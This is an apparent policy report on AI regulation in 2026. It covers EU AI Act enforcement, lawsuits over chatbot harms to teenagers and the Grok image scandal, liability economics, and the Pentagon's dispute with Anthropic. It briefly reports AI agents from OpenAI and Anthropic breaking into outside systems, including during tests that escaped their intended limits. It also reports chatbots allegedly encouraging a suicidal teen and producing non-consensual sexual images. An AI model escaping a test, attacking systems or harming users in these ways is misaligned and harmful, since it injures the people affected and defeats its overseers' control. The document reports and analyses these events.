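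Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the Legislature will decide what happens to the recommendations. Congress could limit what states can do, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that discourages state regulation of AI. Several members of Congress have since proposed bills with mandatory audits, incident reports and shutdown mechanisms, but Tam notes that none has become law.

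## The European Union's rules for the most capable models

The European Union can order a developer to take a model off the European market and fine the developer a share of its worldwide revenue. California's frontier AI law provides neither power. Both come from the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that covers many kinds of AI, from hiring software to chatbots. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules for the most capable models through its AI Office. As of early December 2026, the Commission was not publicly known to have used either power.

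### What the Act requires of developers

The Act's strictest rules for models apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the law presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can add a smaller model that is equally capable. A company can argue that its model is harmless despite passing the threshold, but the rules apply unless the Commission agrees.

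The full text is in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The developer of such a model must:

- test it with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, sale or use
- report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay"
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack

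The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The notice can therefore be due long before a launch. A company that plans a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations over 100 days knows beforehand that it will pass the threshold, and does so on the second day. California's government may not learn of the same model until the day of its release.

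In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2, 2027, and for those built into regulated products to August 2, 2028. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The Omnibus also banned "nudification" apps. It did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, which began in August 2025, or the Commission's power to enforce them, which began on August 2, 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

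### How the Code of Practice turns duties into steps

The Act doesn't explain how to assess a systemic risk or how much risk is too much. Independent experts wrote a voluntary Code of Practice to fill this gap, and the EU published it on July 10, 2025. Its safety and security chapter takes a developer through roughly these steps:

1. Within four weeks of notifying the Commission, the company adopts a framework that explains how it will judge risks and which risks it will accept.
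2. It examines at least four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.
3. It tests the model and brings in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find suitable evaluators.
4. It decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If not, it must add safeguards or hold the model back.
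5. It sends the AI Office a report on the model by the time of the launch, or up to 15 business days later if it provides an interim report.
6. It monitors the model after release and reports serious incidents, within five days in the case of a serious cybersecurity breach.

The company can release the model without an official's approval. It also chooses its own standard for acceptable risk, which tempts it to be vague, as California's law does. But a vague framework protects a company less in Europe. California mainly enforces what the developer has promised, whereas the AI Act itself requires the developer to assess and reduce the risk, and the Commission can decide that a framework fails to do so.

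Signing the Code gives a company a recognized way to show that it complies with the law, but does not exempt it from the law. Companies that do not sign must convince the Commission that their own methods are adequate. The AI Office also promised that, until August 2026, it would treat signatories as acting in good faith if they had not yet carried out every commitment, and would help them launch models in Europe without delay. The Commission must take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

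The Code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta refused to sign in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act, but it has to prove compliance in another way. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, complaining that other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright rules overreached. Its choice suggests that the safety steps were not every critic's main objection.

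### What the Commission can do to a developer

| Power | When the Commission can use it |
|---|---|
| Demand documents and information | To check whether the developer complies |
| Evaluate the model itself | When the information it has gathered is insufficient, for example |
| Request new safeguards | After an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk |
| Request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Where "necessary and appropriate" |
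| Fine the developer | After finding that it broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

The law describes the middle steps as requests, but a developer that refuses one risks a fine. Under *Article 93*, if a developer offers safeguards during talks with the AI Office, the European Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. This may prove to be the most useful power, because it can secure safeguards without a long dispute over what the Act already required.

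The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in turnover could be fined up to $1.5 billion, which is 11 days of its revenue and 1,500 times the most California can charge for one violation. A 1% chance of that fine has an expected cost of $15 million, more than the nearly $10 million OpenAI gained in the earlier example by releasing a model a week early.

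The limit on fines is based on the previous year's revenue, so it is lower relative to current revenue for a company that is growing quickly. If a developer's revenue rose from $20 billion to $50 billion in a year, the largest fine the Commission could impose during the second year would be $600 million. The developer has the right to answer the preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

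Losing access to the market could cost more. If Europe provided a fifth of that company's $50 billion in revenue, three months without European sales would cost it $2.5 billion, although a company that withdrew one model could keep some customers by offering an older one. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam says he expects orders to correct problems to outnumber large fines in the first year, and thinks being told to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine.

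### Four months of enforcement

During the first year that the duties applied, the Commission could not punish anyone for breaking them. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on warnings from a panel of independent scientists until August 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore faced no risk of a fine under these rules for many of their decisions that year, including Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview.

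The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as August 29. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said that questions about safety went to around 10 companies with the most advanced models, and questions about copyright and training data went to around 20. She confirmed in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko* that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients.

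The Commission also asked about the summer's breaches. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models had broken into three organizations during tests that mistakenly gave them internet access. Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before telling the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. They also voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

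On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission has not announced that it has asked for a recall.

KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic two requests each and received the replies on November 24. It asked how many incidents had occurred, whether they had affected European companies and how the developers had since changed their risk assessments. On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed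 only that it was assessing the replies. At that point, no formal proceeding, compulsory evaluation, request for a withdrawal or fine under the rules for general-purpose models was public.

The public record may leave out much of the AI Office's work. The office prefers to begin with private technical talks, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. A developer could have changed a model after such talks without either side announcing it. Private talks may solve a problem faster than a formal case, but they make it hard for outsiders to tell whether the regulator is effective or lenient.

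### Whether the law covers a model that escapes from a test

The investigation of the breaches may fail because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the law "very clearly" does not apply to these activities. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not police testing as such, but argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

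The comparison supports having such a rule, but it doesn't show that the Act contains one. The Act defines placing a model on the market as first supplying it for distribution or use in a commercial activity. An agent that breaks into a company's servers has not been supplied to that company in any ordinary sense. The exemption does exclude "testing in real world conditions", but this phrase more naturally describes a planned trial than an accident.

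The Commission can argue more strongly from the duty to assess risks from a model's "development". That word would mean little if developers could ignore everything before a launch. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breaches could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. But even then, the duty most clearly covers the development of models that a company later sells, and OpenAI deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key part in the attack. Anthropic may be in a weaker position if any of the models in its three incidents was already on sale in Europe, because the exemption covers only activity before a model reaches the market.

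### Models used only inside a company or sold only elsewhere

The Commission's guidelines extend the law to some internal use. The Commission considers a model to be on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that a company uses internally to answer customers' questions would probably count. A company that uses a model only to design the next model could claim the exemption for scientific research and development.

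The unclear cases lie between these two. Suppose an unreleased model writes most of the code for a chatbot that Europeans use. The Commission could argue that the coding is essential to the service, and the developer could reply that customers never interact with the unreleased model. The guidelines are not binding, so only the Court of Justice can settle the question. Until it rules, internal research is where the law's coverage is least clear.

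A developer can also launch a model in the United States and keep it out of Europe. The Commission then has little direct power over the model, yet a criminal in another country could still use it to attack a European hospital. Duties to test a model and assess its risks do much more to reduce such harm than a rule that only delays the European launch. A company that plans to sell the model in Europe later has to do most of this work anyway, and the results apply to the same model everywhere.

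### Did the rules change any releases?

So far, the rules have most clearly affected the documents companies write. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to follow the European Code, and the AI Office reports that most of the relevant developers have signed the Code and are implementing it. These companies now have to explain their safety decisions to officials who can demand more detail. That improves oversight, but nobody has publicly identified a model that a developer delayed or withheld because of it.

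The Act may also have encouraged outside testing. The August questions covered external evaluation, and Virkkunen said the Commission had sent companies guidance on how to conduct it. OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors followed in November, which is consistent with European influence. But OpenAI had many other reasons to want outside testing after the Hugging Face breach, and it has not publicly credited the AI Act. It is also hard to tell whether the Act influenced OpenAI's new rules on training and internal use, published six days before the Commission received the companies' replies, because American authorities were pressing the company too by then.

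The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is not evidence of a European effect either, since OpenAI withheld the model everywhere.

Several well-known European delays came from other laws:

| Product | What happened in the EU | Main legal issue |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Google put off a planned launch in June 2023 after questions from Ireland's privacy regulator, then launched in July | Privacy law |
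| Meta's AI assistant | Meta put off the launch in June 2024 and released a limited version in March 2025 | Privacy law |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Apple announced a delay in June 2024 and released the features in spring 2025 | The Digital Markets Act, a competition law |
| Meta's Llama models that process images | From 2024, Meta's licence excluded companies based in the EU | Meta cited unpredictable EU regulation in general |

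All of these decisions came before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Meta may have written the Llama licence with the coming rules in mind, but the duties cannot have directly delayed the other three products. The Digital Markets Act, a competition law, has also led to penalties sooner than the AI Act. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google a total of €890 million under it, and in September Google changed how its search results display its own services, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

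A company may withhold a product out of caution, but people still lose the benefit of using it, and the company can use their frustration to press for weaker rules. When Apple delayed new features, it said that the competition law's requirement to work with other companies' products could force it to compromise users' privacy and security. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, took the delay as an admission that the features would restrict competition. Apple had an interest in blaming the law and Vestager in defending it.

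The changes a company makes before a late launch help distinguish between these explanations. Google gave users more information and control over their data before it launched Bard in Europe, so Europeans waited a few weeks for better protection. If a company launches the same product months later, after regulators relax a rule, bargaining becomes more likely. A company that sells a product everywhere except Europe probably doesn't consider it too dangerous to release, even if it tells Europeans otherwise.

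Virkkunen said in AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* that companies' warnings might be marketing, but that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. The Act is less strict, since it lets a developer release a dangerous model if its safeguards reduce the risk enough. Outsiders can't easily check how often European rules delay a model, because the Commission declined to say which versions of the companies' models are available in the EU.

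### Who reads the companies' reports

Pisonero Hernández said in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that the AI Office had more than 140 employees in June 2026, including over 40 in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported an expansion of 38 people just before enforcement began. If 40 safety staff were divided evenly among the 10 or so companies that received safety questions, there would be about four for each company.

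Four specialists could find gaps in a risk report and ask good questions about it, but they would struggle to repeat a large developer's tests on every new model, especially in only a few weeks. Virkkunen acknowledged that models have become harder to evaluate and that evaluating them requires a high level of expertise and enough time.

The AI Office also has a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, and a panel of 60 independent experts. The panel held a special meeting on October 9 about models escaping control and AI improving itself. Zenner (2025), an adviser in the European Parliament, had warned in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that national quotas could fill the panel with people who know too little about frontier models. He wanted more people with experience testing models independently of the companies. Member states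 had pressed for at least one expert from each country, and 48 of the 60 seats had to go to people from the EU and four neighboring countries.

Employees could help the office find problems that a company leaves out of its reports. The office's whistleblower tool lets engineers and contractors report them and answer follow-up questions anonymously. The office also accepts complaints from companies that build products on another developer's model. These companies may notice failures that the developer has missed or ignored.

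Access to the models themselves matters more for checking a company's claims. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, the Commission could not yet compel the company to provide access, though Anthropic later offered the model to the EU's cybersecurity agency. Since August the Commission has been able to require access for an evaluation, but in September it was still building secure facilities to test the most advanced models itself.

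## Lawsuits and bans over harm to users

Older laws on defective products, consumer protection and illegal images have already changed AI products, while the new AI safety laws are not known to have stopped a release. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for teenagers, OpenAI gave parents some control over ChatGPT, and xAI limited what its Grok chatbot would do with photos of real people. All three kept their models in use but changed who could use their products or what people could use them for.

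| Company | Legal threat | First change | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Wrongful-death suit, October 2024 | Limits on sexual chats with minors, the same day | No open-ended chat for under-18s from November 25, 2025 |
| OpenAI | Wrongful-death suit, August 2025 | Parental controls, about five weeks later | Age prediction, January 2026 |
| xAI | Orders, investigations and national blocks from January 2, 2026 | Image tool on X restricted to paying users, January 9 | Limits on editing photos of real people, January 14 |

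### Character.AI's teenage users

Character.AI runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play fictional or real people. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, became deeply attached to one of the chatbots and died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had licensed the startup's technology and rehired the founders. Character.AI introduced limits on sexual conversations with minors the day she sued, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. It had presumably prepared them before seeing her complaint, perhaps because it expected a lawsuit.

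The larger change took another year. By then more families had sued, and the Federal Trade Commission was questioning seven companies about chatbots and children. On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would limit under-18s to two hours of open-ended chat a day and end their access to it by November 25 (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). The company said it was responding to news reports and to feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents (SiliconANGLE, 2025). It did not cite the lawsuits as a reason, though it had an obvious legal motive to leave them out. The change affected about 10% of its 20 million users.

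Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for several of the families, said he had not seen a company take responsibility like this in 30 years of litigation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*. Meetali Jain, another of the families' lawyers, told Nolan that Character.AI had not explained how it would check ages or help teenagers who suddenly lost a chatbot they depended on.

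The ban worked only partly. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, reports that Character.AI introduced age checks for Australian users in early 2026, after the regulator demanded information about its safeguards. Smaller developers also set up services for the displaced teenagers and advertised them on social media, according to the law firm CMS. Teenagers who moved to these services may be worse off, because a small company has less to lose from a lawsuit.

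### ChatGPT after the death of Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in August, alleging that ChatGPT had given him information about suicide methods and encouraged him. They also alleged that OpenAI had cut short the safety testing of GPT-4o, the model he used, to launch it a day before a Google event. The suit therefore challenges the decision to release the model as well as the product's safeguards.

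OpenAI launched parental controls on September 29. Parents who link their account to their teenager's can set hours of use, switch off some features and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. In January 2026, OpenAI began using people's behavior to estimate whether they were under 18, so that it could apply stricter limits to minors who had not given their real age. Adults it mistook for minors could prove their age with a selfie.

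Parental controls don't protect teenagers whose parents never link an account, and teenagers can get around them by logging out. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that OpenAI also stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s but relaxed some mental health restrictions a month later.

*Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) describes 1,050 experiments on ChatGPT and four other chatbots in December 2025 and January 2026. The researchers posed as users of different ages, including children under 13, whom the companies' policies generally bar. When the supposed children stated their age or school grade, the chatbots could estimate their age with 93–99% accuracy, but none blocked them. Most of this testing probably took place before OpenAI introduced age prediction, which targets a different age limit. Still, the companies had not made the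 chatbots act on the age information they often had.

A later case raises doubts about the alerts. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026, 23 days after asking ChatGPT about ending his life. His parents allege that OpenAI never warned them, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). In August, OpenAI added ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stronger limits.

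OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, but gave low use as the reason. It had removed the model in August 2025, before the Raines sued, and restored it almost immediately because subscribers complained. The lawsuits may have made OpenAI more eager to retire a model that many plaintiffs blamed, but the company already wanted to move users to newer models.

### Grok and photos of real people

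In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to undress people in photos, mostly women, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

India ordered X to act on January 2, 2026, and French ministers referred the images to prosecutors. On January 9, X restricted the image tool in Grok's public replies to paying subscribers. The British government objected that this turned an unlawful service into a premium one. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend. Britain's regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation that could lead to a fine of 10% of worldwide revenue. On January 14, California's attorney general announced an investigation. The same day, X said it would stop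 all users, including subscribers, from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

The flood of public images subsided, but the limits often failed in private use. When Reuters reporters tested Grok later that month with photos of themselves and colleagues, it produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 requests, often after the reporters had said that the person did not consent. The victims suffered most of the harm. xAI mainly lost a feature, although women in the images also sued it.

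The scandal led the European Parliament and the EU's member states to add a ban on "nudification" apps to the Digital Omnibus, the July 2026 amendment to the AI Act. The ban has applied since December 2, 2026, and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Practices the Act bans outright carry its highest fines, €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. In its negotiating position, Parliament exempted systems with effective measures to prevent such images, which implies it wanted the ban to cover general chatbots without such measures. It is too early to judge the ban, which took 11 months to take effect. xAI had already changed Grok within weeks of the scandal.

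### What a claimant has to prove

A person who sues a company over an injury generally has to show that the company was careless toward someone it had a duty to protect, or sold a defective product, and that this caused the harm. OpenAI disputes all of these points.

OpenAI argues that it had no duty to warn anyone before a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University because it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. To dispute that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death, OpenAI argues that his misuse of the chatbot contributed to it, that he had suicidal thoughts years before he used ChatGPT, and that people he turned to ignored him. A jury could accept much of this and still find OpenAI partly responsible, since a death can have more than one legal cause.

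Whether a chatbot counts as a product matters because a company can be liable for a defective product even if it wasn't careless. In May 2025 the judge in Garcia's case let the product liability claims proceed. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says the court found that the chatbot was a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says it left the question open. The order treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a service. In October 2026 it asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the Florida shooting, arguing in part that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

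Companies also have two broader defenses. Section 230, a 1996 US law, protects websites from liability for what their users post, and the First Amendment protects speech. Plaintiffs try to avoid both by suing over a product's design. On June 9, 2026, a California judge upheld a jury's verdict against Meta and YouTube on this basis, finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed a child regardless of the content she saw (Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*). Meta expects to win on appeal. Section 230 should help AI developers less, because a chatbot generates its own answers. But psychological harm alone may not be enough for a product liability claim in every state. In a gambling case, a federal court held that New York law requires a physical injury.

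### Why a company might settle

A lawsuit can harm a company even if it expects to win. Before trial, each side must hand over relevant documents, a process called discovery. An AI developer may have to disclose test results, staff warnings and messages about launch dates. A settlement usually ends discovery, which helps the company keep such documents private.

*Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026) reports that Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's suit and four others. The terms were not immediately available. Settling spared the families the risk of losing, but no court ruled on whether the app was defective, so the next family to sue would have to argue that again.

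OpenAI would find it harder to end its cases by settling. A California court coordinated 12 cases against the company in February, and by October OpenAI faced dozens. On October 14, eight states sued it separately, alleging that ChatGPT harms young users and that OpenAI misleads people about its safety. They want penalties, damages, the profits OpenAI made from young users who were harmed, and changes to the product. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that the states also want OpenAI not to develop models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. A court order like that would affect model development far more than any parental control, but the states would have to connect the order to the harms they prove.

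OpenAI replied that it has industry-leading protections for young people and wants rules for the whole industry, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). No verdict against an AI developer over a user's death was known by early December 2026.

Meta's case gives an idea of how large these suits can become. In August 2026, Meta settled claims that Facebook and Instagram harmed minors and that it had deceived the public. The agreements, one with many states and another with Texas, require many product changes and could cost about $18 billion, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). That is about a month of Meta's 2025 revenue, or more than four months of OpenAI's revenue at its late-2026 rate. It is also 12 times the largest fine the EU could impose on a company with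 $50 billion in turnover under its rules for general-purpose models. Lawyers told The Information that the deal would probably not help Meta with its other suits over underage users (*Meta's Settlement Ends One Big Battle But the Wider Legal War Looms*).

AI developers cannot count on insurance to cover much of the cost of a large lawsuit. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one of its sources disputed the figure. That amount would pay a sixtieth of a settlement the size of Meta's. Several insurers have also asked US regulators to let them exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies.

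### Why the companies moved quickly

These changes look fast only when measured from the legal threat. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for teenagers 21 months after Sewell Setzer died, and OpenAI introduced parental controls more than five months after Adam Raine died.

Once the threats arrived, though, the companies could not easily argue that the danger was speculative. Garcia and the Raines could tell a court and the public whom they had lost, and they had chat logs. Anybody on X could see what Grok was doing. A developer disputing a forecast about bioweapons can point to uncertainty about p, the chance of serious harm in the release model, but xAI could not do that with pictures already on its own network.

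The companies also gave up little by making these changes. Teenagers were a tenth of Character.AI's users, and the company, which was losing money on computing, may even have saved some by serving them less. OpenAI kept its teenage users, and xAI kept nearly all of Grok. None of the three had to let a rival launch a better model first.

Pressure from several authorities probably mattered most for Grok. X could have withdrawn from Indonesia or fought Ofcom, but fighting half a dozen governments over a feature that brought in little money made no sense. Character.AI also had several authorities to worry about. The day before it announced its ban, two US senators proposed legislation on chatbots and minors. Pressure from multiple authorities explains less about OpenAI, which promised parental controls within a week or so of a single family's lawsuit.

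### Damages that a company cannot pay

Liability corrects ordinary harms partly because they happen more than once. A lawsuit comes too late for the first family harmed, but the company can learn from it before another family is harmed. A rare catastrophe may happen without any earlier case for the company to learn from.

Limited assets weaken the deterrent further. Consider an invented company that can pay at most $50 billion, and suppose that a quarter of claims against it succeed:

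| | Frequent injuries | Rare catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | 100 people a year, $10 million each | 0.1% chance a year of $1 trillion |
| Expected harm a year | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Most the company could pay | All of it | $50 billion |
| Expected damages a year | $250 million | $12.5 million |

The two dangers are equally bad on average, but the company has 20 times as much reason to prevent the injuries. A quarter is probably too high for the catastrophe, because if criminals used a model to help build a weapon, investigators might never identify the model, and the developer would argue that the criminals were the cause.

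A company's value before a disaster is also a poor guide to what victims could collect afterward. Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023, but it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. The company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) puts the winning bids at just over $52 million in total, including $20 million from Disney for a technology licence and some legal claims. A judge still had to approve the sales. Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) reports that the company told the court its legal costs had contributed to the collapse, but that its business was unsustainable even without them. Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* reports that it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

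Bankruptcy usually pauses lawsuits. In May 2026 a judge halted two voice actors' case against the AI company Lovo after the company filed for bankruptcy, listing assets of $245,224, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026). The families who sued Character.AI could also sue Google, which is richer, but if a company as large as Google caused a disaster it couldn't pay for, the victims would have no larger company to sue.

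### Three ways to strengthen liability

Legislators or courts could make developers strictly liable for certain dangers, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. This would help where nobody can say what a careful developer would have done. Opponents argue that strict liability would punish companies for misuse they could not prevent and discourage useful products. Developers would still be unable to pay damages that exceed their assets, and victims would still have to prove which model caused the harm.

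Compulsory insurance would address developers' limited assets. Insurers would have a reason to inspect a developer's safeguards and charge more for weak ones, so the developer would pay for risk before any accident. US nuclear operators must buy private insurance and, after a serious accident, contribute to a shared fund. Together these provide roughly $16 billion. But insurers have decades of records on reactors and almost none on frontier models. One flaw in a widely used model could also produce thousands of claims at once, a kind of loss insurers try hard to avoid. Even $16 billion would cover less than 2% of the trillion-dollar disaster in the example.

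The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a more unusual remedy, punitive damages for near misses. When a model causes a small harm that reveals a risk of a much larger one, a court would order the developer to pay damages based on the part of the larger harm it could never cover. In the example, that part is $950 billion and the harm has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, which averages $950 million a year. If near misses happened once a decade, the damages for each would have to be $9.5 billion. The company could pay that, and it would face the damages before a catastrophe instead of after one. The Hugging Face attack is close to the kind of event Weil has in mind.

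American courts would probably not award so much under current law. They usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has indicated that awards should rarely reach ten times the compensation for actual harm. If a near miss did $15 million of damage, nine times that would be $135 million, about a seventieth of the $9.5 billion in the example. A court would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that had never happened. A developer facing $9.5 billion in damages for each near miss would have a strong reason to hide it, so the remedy would depend on incident reporting that the company could not easily evade.

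## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and federal orders on releases

California and the European Union have pushed AI developers toward more caution, but in February 2026 the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic loosen its limits and punished the company when it refused. In June, another federal department issued an order that led Anthropic to take its two most advanced models offline. Officials feared that users could get around the models' safeguards.

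### The two uses Anthropic refused

US intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let military users do some things it did not allow ordinary customers to do, such as offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). These prohibitions existed only in the terms of use. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts and could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it.

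That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions under this pressure but kept these two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

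Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it did not, he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage or subvert military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it serve the military without restrictions. The threats implied that Claude was both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

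Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even outside defense. He signed the formal designation on March 3. Under Secretary Emil Michael had justified it in a four-page memo that called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a new contract.

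One company's refusal to allow a use does little to prevent it if a rival will allow it. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break between the Pentagon and Anthropic. In a leaked memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards OpenAI had reportedly negotiated as "safety theater", though as the head of a competitor he was not a neutral judge. Hegseth had already told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns.

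### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The government argues that elected officials, acting within the law, should set military policy. Voters can replace a president, and Congress can forbid a kind of weapon or surveillance, but neither can remove the head of a private company. Commanders also need to know that a system will work when they use it. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to its limits. If so, the Pentagon had a good practical reason to object, because commanders would not want to have to call a supplier during an attack.

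Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Anthropic's case is stronger on weapons than on surveillance, because a developer knows a lot about how its model fails. Congress should decide what surveillance the law allows, and a supplier's terms of use are a poor substitute for that decision. But the government's argument justifies only buying from another supplier, not making a defense contractor stop using Claude for work unrelated to the military. Yale Journal on Regulation's *D.C. Circuit Review* points out that the Pentagon could have ended its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary procurement channels.

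### Two courts reach different results

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9. The California court suspended the measures before it on March 26. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused on April 8 to suspend the designation under the other law. Their final rulings also differed:

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a defense procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
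| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Also covers a supplier that "otherwise manipulates" a product |
| Bad motive needed | Yes | No |
| Court's view of why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
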